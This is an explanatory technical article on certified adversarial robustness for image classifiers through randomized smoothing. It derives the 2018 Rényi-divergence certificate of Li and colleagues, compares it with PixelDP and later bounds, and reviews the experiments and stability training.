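# Certified robustness through Rényi divergence: the 2018 method of Li et al. and its limits in high dimensions

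## Adversarial examples, added noise and the first noise-based guarantee

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, has certified robustness at a given input if a mathematical proof shows that no change below a stated size alters its answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained such proofs for large neural networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They classified many copies of the input with random noise added, took the most frequent answer, and bounded the effect of a change with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number of input coordinates does not appear in their certificate, provided the noise has the same strength everywhere. High-dimensional inputs become a problem when the strength of the noise differs from one input to the next, an extension that dates from 2021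 and 2022.

### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. To a person, an altered picture usually looks unchanged. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard illustration, in which a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. Modern classifiers are still sensitive to small perturbations, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from this problem.

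A classifier receives an image as a vector, a list of numbers called coordinates. The number of coordinates is the dimension, N. A greyscale picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so N = 784. A picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so N = 3,072.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for combining the changes to all coordinates into one number. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If each one shifts by 0.01, the perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.01, ℓ2 size 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55, and ℓ1 size 30.7. An attacker who changes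 only one coordinate can move it by 0.55, more than half its range, with the same ℓ2 size. Gaussian noise, the kind that matters most here, gives guarantees in the ℓ2 norm.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most early defences were what Lecuyer and colleagues call "best effort". They changed the network or its training in ways that stopped the known attacks, but better attacks then defeated them. Model distillation was one such defence. Some researchers also argued that camera movement would spoil adversarial examples in the real world, until others built examples that survive rotation and scaling. By early 2018 the main defence that still held up was adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that even with this defence,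 one can usually conclude only that a specific attack failed to break a prediction.

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation up to some size, including those from attacks not yet invented. The proof may be conservative, so a sound method may fail to certify an input that is safe, but it must never certify one that is unsafe.

The certified defences of early 2018 relied on the specifics of a network's layers and activation functions, so each worked only for certain architectures and had been tried only on small networks.

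### Voting over noisy copies

Noise-based methods don't require analyzing the network's internals. They start with any ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, and run it on the input x after adding independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each coordinate. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under this noise. The probability of that class is p_A, and the probability of the runner-up is p_B (Li and colleagues write p_(1) and p_(2)). Randomized smoothing means building g in this way and using these probabilities to prove its robustness.

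Suppose f classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph x and labels 830 of them "cat", 120 "dog" and 50 something else. Then g outputs "cat", with p_A about 0.83 and p_B about 0.12. If an attacker replaces x with x′, and the distance between them is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of x′ have almost the same distribution as those of x, so the share of "cat" votes can change only slightly. A certified radius is a distance within which provably no perturbation can change the output of g.

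The proof applies only to g, and f may remain as vulnerable to small changes in an image as before. The proof also guarantees only that g's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, and that prediction can be wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

The guarantee is of little use unless f classifies noisy images accurately. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy fell to nearly zero. A larger σ reduces the effect of a given perturbation, but it also obscures more of the image.

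### Estimating the probabilities

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly. That would mean measuring how much of the noise distribution falls in the region where f outputs "cat", and this region is very complex and has 3,072 dimensions. Instead, one can estimate p_A by drawing noise samples, running the network on each noisy input and counting how often it outputs "cat".

The observed share of votes varies by chance, so the certificate replaces it with a cautious estimate of p_A, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. Given 830 "cat" votes out of 1,000 and an error allowance of 0.1%, the bound is the value of p_A at which 830 or more such votes would occur with a probability of 0.1%. That value is about 0.79, and any smaller p_A would make the observed count even less likely. The calculation uses the exact distribution of the count rather than a bell-curve approximation, which matters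 when p_A is close to 1. If all the votes agree, the usual approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if p_A were certainly 1. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for n unanimous votes is 0.001^(1/n), or 0.933 for 100 votes and 0.99993 for 100,000. A finite sample therefore limits the certified radius, however confident the classifier is.

The certificate also requires an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, p_B. Li and colleagues compute bounds for both probabilities and apply a Bonferroni correction, which splits the allowed error probability between them so that both bounds hold together. Cohen and colleagues more simply set p_B to 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, which gives 0.21 in the example. They also use 100 draws to pick the leading class and 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its probability, because reusing the same draws would tend to overestimate the probability of a class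 that won partly by luck. The certificate can be wrong only if the sample is unlucky, and the user sets that risk in advance.

This kind of certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a large benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that certification typically takes tens of thousands of network runs per input. They cut the computation by nearly a factor of ten by sampling in a low-dimensional space of probabilities instead of sampling images. Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one run for the certification step, but they give up the guarantee for each input. Their guarantee only limits how often, on average over future inputs, the method approves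 a prediction that an attacker has changed.

### Rényi divergence

What is still missing is the step from "the noise clouds overlap" to a number. Write P for the distribution of votes at x and Q for the distribution at x′. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p_i (q_i/p_i)^α,

where the sum runs over the classes; for continuous quantities such as noisy pixels, an integral over densities takes its place. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the ratios q_i/p_i move away from 1. A higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. With P = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), the divergence of order 2 is ln 1.5625 ≈ 0.45. As α grows without limit it rises to ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92, the logarithm of the largest ratio. It is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping P and Q changes the order-2 value to 0.31.

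Three of its properties carry the later derivations, and van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove them all.

Processing the data cannot increase the divergence. Grouping outcomes replaces their separate probability ratios with an average, and because the curve z^α bends upward, the power of an average is at most the average of the powers. Smoothing depends on this property. The base classifier turns a noisy picture into a class, so the divergence between the votes at x and x′ is at most the divergence between the noisy pictures, whatever network is used.

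The divergence also adds up over independent coordinates. Their joint density is a product, so the sum or integral splits into factors, and the logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum. The divergence between two noisy images in 3,072 dimensions is therefore the sum of 3,072 divergences between one-dimensional bell curves.

Finally, as α tends to 1, the divergence tends to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i), the most common measure of this kind in statistics and machine learning. Its value in the example is 0.22. At α = 1 the sum inside the logarithm equals 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the formula is a difference quotient whose limit is the derivative at that point. If α approaches 1 from above and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is finite, the limit also requires the Rényi divergence to be finite for some order above 1, which is true for any two Gaussians with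 positive variance.

Rényi divergence is one of several measures that could compare the two vote distributions. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, argue for it on the grounds that it is easy to compute for Gaussian and related noise, and that a bound on it also bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.

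### PixelDP

The first guarantee of this type used a different yardstick. In February 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues presented PixelDP, a defence that takes its mathematics from differential privacy. Differential privacy is a way of publishing results from a database without exposing any one person's record: one adds enough randomness that the results would look much the same with that record changed. Formally, a randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two neighbouring databases d and d′ and any set S of outputs,

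P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if they lie within a distance L of each other, and the output is the classification. The differential privacy inequality then limits how far any class probability can move between neighbours, which is what a robustness proof needs. Nobody's privacy is at stake, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this use of differential privacy "conceptual rather than sociological".

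The argument takes three lines. At a perturbed image the leading class keeps a probability of at least (p_A − δ)/e^ε. Every other class has at most e^ε · p_B + δ. The leader stays in front if the first quantity exceeds the second, which rearranges to

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Lecuyer and colleagues state this for average scores between 0 and 1, and votes are the special case in which each score is 0 or 1. The inequality already accounts for the worst effect of δ, so δ is not a probability that the certificate fails. The only remaining uncertainty comes from sampling.

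In an appendix comparing PixelDP with their own bound, Li and colleagues print the last term as (1 + e^ε), without the δ. This looks like a misprint, since the original has the δ. Without it, the term would always exceed 2, and because no probability exceeds 1, PixelDP could never certify anything. But the same appendix finds the newer bound "more than twice as high" as PixelDP's when p_A and p_B are far apart, which makes sense only if PixelDP's radius is above zero.

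The radius comes from a standard result on how much Gaussian noise buys a given level of privacy. With noise level σ on the pixels, the procedure is (ε, δ)-private for perturbations of ℓ2 size up to

L = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), for ε ≤ 1.

The user can choose any ε and δ that satisfy the condition on p_A and p_B, so the best choice is the pair that gives the largest L. For the cat, with p_A = 0.79 and p_B = 0.21, that pair is near ε = 0.58 and δ = 0.043, and the radius is about 0.22σ. The exact bound that Cohen and colleagues found a year later gives 0.81σ for the same probabilities. The restriction to ε ≤ 1 also limits the radius. Even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the radius is at most about 0.57σ, although a classifier that gives the same answer under all noise is robust at any distance.

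The guarantee was loose, but it covered networks that no earlier guarantee had. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noise-adding network in front of Inception-v3, a large image classifier from Google, and tested the pair on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% for ℓ2 perturbations below 0.09. That is a very small perturbation for images of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates. Spread evenly, it changes each coordinate by less than a twentieth of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Still, Lecuyer and colleagues reported that nobody had certified anything on a dataset of that size before. A certified prediction typically took 300 noisy runs and 42 times the computation of an ordinary one.

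PixelDP's guarantee was loose because it reduced the overlap of two bell curves to the two numbers ε and δ, not because it relied on a link to privacy. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, including Lecuyer, redid the analysis with a finer definition of privacy, which tracks how well any statistical test could tell the two inputs apart, and recovered the exact radius of 2019. Li and colleagues, later in 2018, kept PixelDP's noise and vote but replaced ε and δ with the Rényi divergence.

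## The 2018 certificate derived step by step

The certificate relies on the votes at x, because the attacker may choose any nearby point x′ and the votes there cannot be counted in advance. It compares the smallest shift in the vote that would let another class win with the largest shift that a perturbation of a given size can cause. If the second shift is smaller than the first, no perturbation of that size can change the answer. *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness* (Li et al., 2018), which was later retitled, measures both shifts with the Rényi divergence.

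We number the classes from largest to smallest share of the vote at x, so p_1 = p_A and p_2 = p_B. P is again the vote at x and Q is the vote at x′. Logarithms are natural.

### How far the vote must move

Lemma 1 of the paper gives the smallest divergence D_α(Q‖P) at which Q can have a different winner from P. To find it, take the sum inside the logarithm of D_α(Q‖P),

S = Σ p_i (q_i/p_i)^α,

and look for the Q with the smallest S among those in which class 1 no longer wins. Since α is above 1, the factor 1/(α − 1) in front of the logarithm is positive, and the smallest S goes with the smallest divergence. The printed proof has 1/(1 − α) at this point. That factor is negative, so minimising the printed expression would mean making S as large as possible.

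The smallest value of S at which class 1 can lose its lead occurs at a tie. Suppose some Q puts class j strictly ahead of class 1. S falls all along the straight line from Q to P, because each of its terms is convex and S is lowest at P. Class 1 leads at P, so classes 1 and j must tie somewhere on the line, and S is smaller there than at Q. A tie is not quite a change of winner, but an arbitrarily small extra shift makes it one, so the smallest value of S at a tie is the limit.

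Li and colleagues argue for the tie by swapping. If one class has a smaller p_i but a larger q_i than another, exchanging their q values lowers S. Applied to classes 2 to k, this shows that the runner-up is the class that can challenge class 1 at the lowest S. The swap does not work for class 1 itself, because it would make class 1 the most probable class again and violate the condition that Q has to meet. The straight-line argument covers that case.

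It remains to find the level t of the tie and the shares of the other classes. With q_1 = q_2 = t, the first two terms of S add up to t^α · (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)). Define

M = [(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2]^(1/(1−α)),

the generalised mean of p_A and p_B with exponent 1 − α. The two terms then equal 2M(t/M)^α, which is exactly what they would be if both classes had started from probability M. After this replacement the starting weights are M, M, p_3, …, p_k. They no longer sum to 1 but to

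Z = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M.

S is now a weighted sum of the powers r^α, where r is the ratio of each class's new share to its starting weight. The new shares sum to 1, so the weighted average of the ratios is 1/Z. For a curve that bends upward, the average of the powers is at least the power of the average, and therefore S ≥ Z · (1/Z)^α = Z^(1−α). Equality holds only if all the ratios are the same. The minimiser is therefore

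q_1 = q_2 = M/Z, and q_i = p_i/Z for every other class.

Taking the logarithm of Z^(1−α) and dividing by α − 1 leaves −ln Z. This is the class-change threshold:

T_α = −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M).

If D_α(Q‖P) is below T_α, the winning class is the same at x′ as at x. The normalising constant in the printed proof has −2M where it should have +2M, but the final formula is correct.

Three classes with P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) make a convenient check. At order 2, M is the harmonic mean of 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.4, so Z = 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The tie with the smallest divergence from P is Q = (0.444, 0.444, 0.111), and the threshold is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1054. With the printed sign, Z would be −0.7 and all three shares would be negative. Moving votes only from class 1 to class 2 gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which has a slightly larger divergence of 0.1066. The third class gains a little at the optimum because spreading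 the change over all the classes keeps the largest ratios down.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) restates the lemma with P and Q exchanged, which makes it false. For the same P, the distribution Q = (0.452, 0.452, 0.096) has its top two probabilities tied and gives D_2(P‖Q) ≈ 0.095, below the supposed minimum of 0.105. The error does not affect the paper's radius, because two Gaussians with the same noise level have the same divergence in either direction.

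### How the threshold depends on the probabilities

M always lies between p_B and p_A. It tends to the geometric mean √(p_A p_B) as α approaches 1 and falls toward p_B as α grows without limit. A smaller M means a smaller Z and a higher threshold, so T_α rises with α toward its upper limit, −ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

In practice p_A and p_B are not known exactly, so it matters how T_α responds to them. The derivative of Z with respect to p_B is (M/p_B)^α − 1, which is never negative because M is at least p_B. The derivative with respect to p_A is (M/p_A)^α − 1, which is never positive. Raising p_B therefore lowers the threshold, and raising p_A raises it. This makes it safe to use a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B, because if the true values lie within those bounds, the error can only make the certificate more cautious. Li et al. use the ends of 95% confidence intervals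 in their experiments. The derivative with respect to p_B also confirms that the runner-up has the lowest threshold of any rival class, since the threshold rises as p_B falls.

Lemma 1 is tight, because the tied distribution reaches the threshold exactly. If the final certificate is conservative, the cause must be its bound on how far the votes can move.

### How far a perturbation can move the noisy image

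Take one coordinate. The noisy value has a bell-curve density centred at b for the original input and at a for the perturbed one, with the same σ. The Rényi divergence contains the integral of the first density to the power 1 − α times the second to the power α. Multiplying the two adds their exponents, and completing the square gives

α(z − a)² + (1 − α)(z − b)² = (z − c)² + α(1 − α)(a − b)², with c = αa + (1 − α)b.

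The part with (z − c)² is another bell curve of the same width and integrates to 1, which leaves exp[α(α − 1)(a − b)²/(2σ²)]. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives a divergence of α(a − b)²/(2σ²) for that coordinate.

The divergence adds up over independent coordinates, and the squared changes add up to L², the square of the perturbation's ℓ2 size. For the whole image, then,

D_α = αL²/(2σ²).

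van Erven and Harremoës give the formula for any two one-dimensional Gaussians, including those of unequal width. It has a second term that depends only on the two widths and the order, and vanishes when the widths are equal. With unequal noise levels that term returns once for every coordinate, which is how the dimension later enters the conditions.

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of size L = 0.554, the divergence of order 2 is 1.23, whether the attacker spreads the change over all 3,072 coordinates or puts it into one.

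### The certified radius

Since processing cannot increase the divergence, the divergence between the votes at x′ and at x is at most αL²/(2σ²). If

αL²/(2σ²) < T_α,

the votes cannot have moved far enough for the winner to change. In the example with σ = 0.5, a classifier with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 has an order-2 threshold of 3.23. The perturbation produces only 1.23, so the answer is safe. The cat photograph of the previous section, with p_A = 0.79 and p_B = 0.21, has a threshold of 0.41, and the certificate does not cover a perturbation of that size.

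One order is enough. A change of winner would push the divergence up to the threshold at every α, so a single α at which the divergence falls short rules the change out. The user can therefore pick the most favourable one. Solving for L gives Theorem 2, the main result of the paper. No perturbation of ℓ2 size below

L = σ · √( sup (2/α) · T_α )

changes the answer of the smoothed classifier, where sup stands for the best value over all α > 1.

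Increasing α raises the threshold, but only up to the ceiling. It also makes the divergence produced by a given perturbation grow in direct proportion to α, which eventually outweighs the gain. Zheng and colleagues simplify the choice of α by dividing every divergence by its order. For Gaussian noise the quotient is L²/(2σ²) at every order, so the best α depends only on p_A and p_B. It doesn't change with σ as long as those probabilities stay the same.

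For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 no other class has any votes, and Z is simply 2M. At order 2, M = 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, the threshold is −ln 0.0396 ≈ 3.23, and the radius is σ√3.23 ≈ 1.80σ. Other orders give these values:

| Order α | M | Threshold T_α | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 1 | 0.0995 | 1.61 | 1.797σ |
| 1.2 | 0.0597 | 2.12 | 1.882σ |
| 1.4 | 0.0391 | 2.55 | 1.908σ |
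| 2 | 0.0198 | 3.23 | 1.797σ |
| 5 | 0.0119 | 3.74 | 1.223σ |

The best order is very close to 1.4, and the certified radius is 1.91σ. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.95 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The values at α = 2 and near α = 1 match because both orders give the closed form σ√(−ln(4p_A p_B)) when only two classes have votes. Searching over α increases the radius by 6% here and by less than 1% for the cat. The cat's radius is about 0.65σ, compared with 0.22σ under PixelDP.

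Unlike PixelDP's radius, which stays below 0.57σ, this radius also grows without bound, though slowly, as p_A approaches 1 and p_A p_B approaches 0. In practice, the number of noise samples limits the radius. With the error allowance of 0.1% used earlier and p_B set to 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, going from 100 unanimous votes to 100,000 raises the certified radius only from about 1.2σ to about 3.2σ.

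### What the certificate requires

The formula depends only on p_A, p_B and σ. p_A must exceed p_B, because if they are equal, M equals both, Z is 1 and the threshold is 0. But p_A need not exceed one half. A leader with 40% of the votes is certified to a radius of about 0.46σ if no rival has more than 10%. This requires estimating the runner-up separately, since the simpler choice of setting p_B to 1 − p_A would give the runner-up 60% and the certificate would fail. A separate estimate can also help when the leader has a majority. With p_A = 0.79, lowering the bound on p_B from 0.21 to 0.16 extends the radius from 0.65σ to 0.75σ.

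For fixed probabilities the radius is proportional to σ, but the probabilities rarely stay fixed when σ changes, so more noise can shrink the radius. Suppose doubling σ makes an image harder to recognise and p_A drops from 0.99 to 0.79, with the rest of the votes going to one rival class in both cases. The radius then falls by about a third, from 1.91 to 1.29 times the original σ.

The dimension N does not appear in the formula for the certified radius. The derivation sums the squared change over all N coordinates, and this total is L² by definition. For the same p_A, p_B and σ, an image of a digit with 784 coordinates and a photograph with 268,203 have the same certified ℓ2 radius. This requires the noise level to be the same at x and x′.

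Li and colleagues remark that a single noisy run is enough if the user wants only the classification and not the size of the tolerable attack. However, the theorem's guarantee applies to the most probable class, which a single run returns only with probability p_A. At p_A = 0.99, one run in a hundred returns a different class even without an attack. Under an attack within the certified radius, the theorem guarantees only that the original class remains the most likely output, possibly by a very small margin. A user who wants the certified class therefore has to take enough noisy runs to identify it.

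### Laplace noise and the ℓ1 norm

The proof uses the Gaussian only to find the divergence between two noisy images, so another noise distribution can replace it. Theorem 3 of Li et al. uses Laplace noise, which has density e^(−|z|/λ)/(2λ) and standard deviation λ√2 in each coordinate. The Laplace density has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian.

Moving the centre of this density from x_i to x′_i changes its logarithm at any point by at most |x′_i − x_i|/λ, by the triangle inequality. Over all coordinates, the logarithm of the density ratio is at most the ℓ1 size of the perturbation divided by λ, and some points reach that value. The limit of the Rényi divergence as α goes to infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so at that order the divergence is exactly L_1/λ, where L_1 is the ℓ1 size. The threshold at the same limit is the ceiling found above, with M = p_B. Setting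 the two equal gives the certified ℓ1 radius:

L_1 = −λ ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

The same formula can be derived without Lemma 1. If no event is more than e^D times as likely at x′ as at x, the runner-up has probability at most e^D · p_B at x′. All the classes other than the leader together have probability at most e^D · (1 − p_A), so the leader has at least 1 − e^D · (1 − p_A). The leader therefore remains the most likely class as long as e^D · (1 − p_A + p_B) is below 1. Setting D = L_1/λ gives the radius just stated.

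With two classes the bound is tight, so no larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone. Suppose a classifier uses a single coordinate and returns A whenever its noisy value lies below some boundary. If the boundary is at distance t > 0 above the clean value, then p_A = 1 − e^(−t/λ)/2. Moving the input by t puts it on the boundary, where both classes are equally likely. Solving for t gives t = −λ ln(2(1 − p_A)), which is exactly the certified radius because p_B = 1 − p_A. For p_A = 0.99, the radius is 3.91λ.

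The Laplace certificate is stronger than the Gaussian one for some perturbations and weaker for others. If both kinds of noise have standard deviation σ and both lead to p_A = 0.99, the Laplace radius is 2.77σ in the ℓ1 norm and the Gaussian radius is 1.91σ in the ℓ2 norm. A change to one coordinate has the same size in both norms, so the Laplace certificate allows a larger change. A change spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times as large in the ℓ1 norm as in the ℓ2 norm, so the Gaussian certificate allows a much larger change of this kind.

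With many classes, the Laplace formula can give a smaller radius than PixelDP. Laplace noise satisfies the differential privacy inequality with δ = 0, and PixelDP's condition then gives an ℓ1 radius of (λ/2) · ln(p_A/p_B). For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 this is 2.30λ, well below the Rényi radius of 3.91λ. If the top class has half the votes and 50 other classes have 1% each, which can happen on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, PixelDP's radius is 1.96λ and the Rényi radius is only 0.67λ. The order-infinity divergence of Q from P limits how much any probability can grow. Laplace noise also limits how much a probability can shrink, and only PixelDP's condition uses that fact for the top class. Both certificates are valid, so a user can compute both from the same votes and keep the larger radius. Li and colleagues found their bound strictly higher than PixelDP's in a simulation with Gaussian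 noise, and that result does not extend to this case.

Li and colleagues later cited the ℓ1 result as an advantage over the exact Gaussian analysis of 2019, which relies on noise with the same distribution in every direction. However, even when the bound for one kind of noise is tight, another kind may work better. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports higher certified accuracy in the ℓ1 norm with uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range. At an ℓ1 radius of 2, uniform noise certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16% for the best earlier results with Laplace noise. On ImageNet the figures were 42% and 26%.

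The Rényi certificate cannot use uniform noise. After any shift from x to x′, some noisy images that are possible at x′ are impossible at x. The density ratio is infinite for those images, so the divergence is infinite for every α above 1. A proof that uses D_α therefore restricts the choice of noise, regardless of the network. Hayes (2020) extended Li and colleagues' analysis to show how the choices of divergence and noise affect the guarantee.

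### Noise from the exponential family

Pinot and colleagues widened the argument in 2019 to noise from the exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Its members have densities of the form

exp(⟨t(z), θ⟩ − u(θ) + k(z)),

where θ is a list of parameters, t and k are fixed functions of the noise value z, and u(θ) makes the total probability 1. The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

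The term u(θ) is the same at every point, so it cancels in the log ratio of the densities before and after a shift, leaving only the changes in t and k. If a shift of a given size changes t and k by at most a fixed amount at every z, the log ratio is bounded. The same bound holds for the Rényi divergence at every order, because the divergence never decreases as the order rises and equals the largest log ratio at order infinity. For Laplace noise, t(z) is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, θ is −1/λ, and k is zero. A shift of ℓ1 size L_1 changes t by at most L_1, so the bound is again L_1/λ.

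Gaussian noise belongs to the family but fails the condition. Its t includes z², and a shift by d changes z² by 2zd + d², which grows without bound as z grows. The divergence between two shifted Gaussians is infinite at order infinity, so Pinot and colleagues prove the Gaussian case separately, at finite orders. Their version allows noise that varies in strength by direction and is correlated across coordinates, and it replaces σ² with the smallest variance in any direction. The shape of the noise still has to be the same at every input.

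They also let the noise enter at any layer of the network. Li and colleagues had noted that it could be added after the first layer, given a limit on how much that layer stretches distances. More generally, the layers before the noise can turn an input change of size L into a change of a larger size Δ, which then replaces L in the formula. The layers after the noise only process the noisy values, so they cannot increase the divergence. Adding noise deep in a network therefore requires limiting how much all the earlier layers together stretch distances, which is easy for one layer and gets harder with each additional one.

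Their guarantee is of a different kind from Theorem 2. Li and colleagues certify the winner of a vote. Pinot and colleagues study the randomised network itself, which runs once with noise and returns whatever comes out, and they bound how much its average accuracy can fall under attack. If no allowed perturbation moves the distribution of answers by more than ε in Rényi divergence, the loss of accuracy is at most

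1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H)],

where H is the entropy of the answers at an input, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and E stands for the average over inputs.

This bound is loose because its proof compares two independent noisy runs, which can disagree by chance even on the same image. If the answers at every input split 99 to 1, H is 0.056, and the formula allows a loss of 5 percentage points even with no perturbation (ε = 0), when the true loss is zero. At a perturbation of size σ, where ε = 0.5, it allows a loss of 43 points. For the same 99-to-1 split, Theorem 2 guarantees that the winner of the vote stays the same for perturbations up to 1.91σ. Taking a majority vote removes most of the randomness that loosens the average-accuracy bound.

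Pinot and colleagues also attacked their networks directly. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 95.8% to 82.4%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong method for finding small ℓ2 perturbations, the same noise raised accuracy from 3.4% to 52.3%. Laplace noise of the same standard deviation gave 84.6% without the attack and 49.4% under it. The attack averaged over 80 noise samples at each step, and Pinot and colleagues concede that averaging over many more would strengthen it, so the 52.3% estimates robustness only against an attack of this limited strength.

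## What the 2018 method certified on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

### From an attack paper to a certification paper

The certificate first appeared in the second half of *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, which Li and colleagues posted in September 2018. The paper opens with an attack on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training flattens the loss (the error score that training tries to reduce) around each image. This leaves the gradient, which shows an attacker how to change the pixels, close to zero. The new attack averaged the gradient over many randomly shifted copies of the image, which also picks up the curvature of the loss. With ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, it pushed a leading adversarially trained network below the accuracy of an ordinary one. Li and colleagues concluded that any defence without a proof might fall to the next attack.

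In May 2019 Li, Chen and colleagues retitled the paper and put the certificate first. The version that appeared at the NeurIPS 2019 machine-learning conference cites a separate paper by the same four people for the attack technique, and uses that technique only to test the defence. They also raised the noise level for MNIST from 0.2 to 0.7, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They released their code under a third title, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Gaussian Noise*.

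By then Cohen and colleagues had posted their exact bound, and the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published mention it repeatedly. One reviewer asked how the new certificate could compete with a bound already proved optimal. According to the meta-review, the conference accepted the paper on the basis that its novelty should be judged as if Cohen and colleagues' paper did not exist, but told Li and colleagues to cite and discuss that paper. Later methods certify considerably more, so Li and colleagues' experiments are now of historical interest, but their paper is still a standard reference. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cites it alongside Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues when introducing randomized smoothing.

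### How they ran the certificate

Algorithm 1 of the paper classifies n noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class and the radius from Theorem 2. In the experiments, a test image counted as certified at a given attack size if that class was correct and the radius was larger than the attack size.

Each radius depends on 95% confidence bounds for p_A and p_B, so Li and colleagues multiplied the share of certified images by 0.95. A reviewer found this confusing, because the 95% refers to the random noise and the accuracy to the choice of test images. The objection is fair, but on average the correction is large enough for the results they give in numbers. Let r be the true share of test images on which the smoothed classifier is correct and robust at the given size. Any other image is certified only if its confidence bounds fail, which happens at most 5% of the time. The expected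 share of certified images, s, is therefore at most r + 0.05(1 − r), so r is at least (s − 0.05)/0.95. This lower bound exceeds 0.95s whenever s is above about 51.3%. The lowest certified accuracy they state, 51%, corresponds to an s of 53.7%, which is above this threshold.

### Stability training

A larger gap between p_A and p_B gives a larger radius, so the base classifier should give the same answer on most noisy copies. PixelDP's training simply added noise to the training images. Li and colleagues instead used stability training, which Stephan Zheng and three co-authors had introduced in 2016 to make networks cope with noisy and distorted pictures. For an image x and a noisy copy x′, the loss is

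(ordinary loss on x) + γ · [−Σ P(j|x) ln P(j|x′)],

where P(j|x) is the probability that the network's output layer assigns to class j, the sum runs over the classes, and γ sets the weight of the second term. The 2018 version used γ = 1.

The first term trains the network to predict the correct label from the clean image. The second, a cross-entropy, penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy images. If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image and 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy one, the second term is 0.55. If the noisy output is also 0.9 and 0.1, the term falls to 0.33. It reaches zero only when the network assigns probability 1 to the same class on both images, so it encourages confident predictions as well as matching ones.

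Stability training alone does not make a network robust. A network can classify 99% of noisy copies correctly and still be wrong at a few points very close to the image. Random noise almost never hits those points, but an attacker looks for them. Voting over noisy copies removes this weakness because, even if an attacker moves the image to such a point, most of the copies lie elsewhere. When Li and colleagues turned off the noise at test time (σ = 0), the network was vulnerable again.

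Test-time noise also separates the method from adversarial logit pairing, an earlier defence that adds none. Both training losses penalise differences between two outputs, but in logit pairing the second image is an adversarial example generated during training. Later work showed that logit pairing did not provide robustness. Li and colleagues call their combination of training loss and test-time noise Stability Training with Noise (STN).

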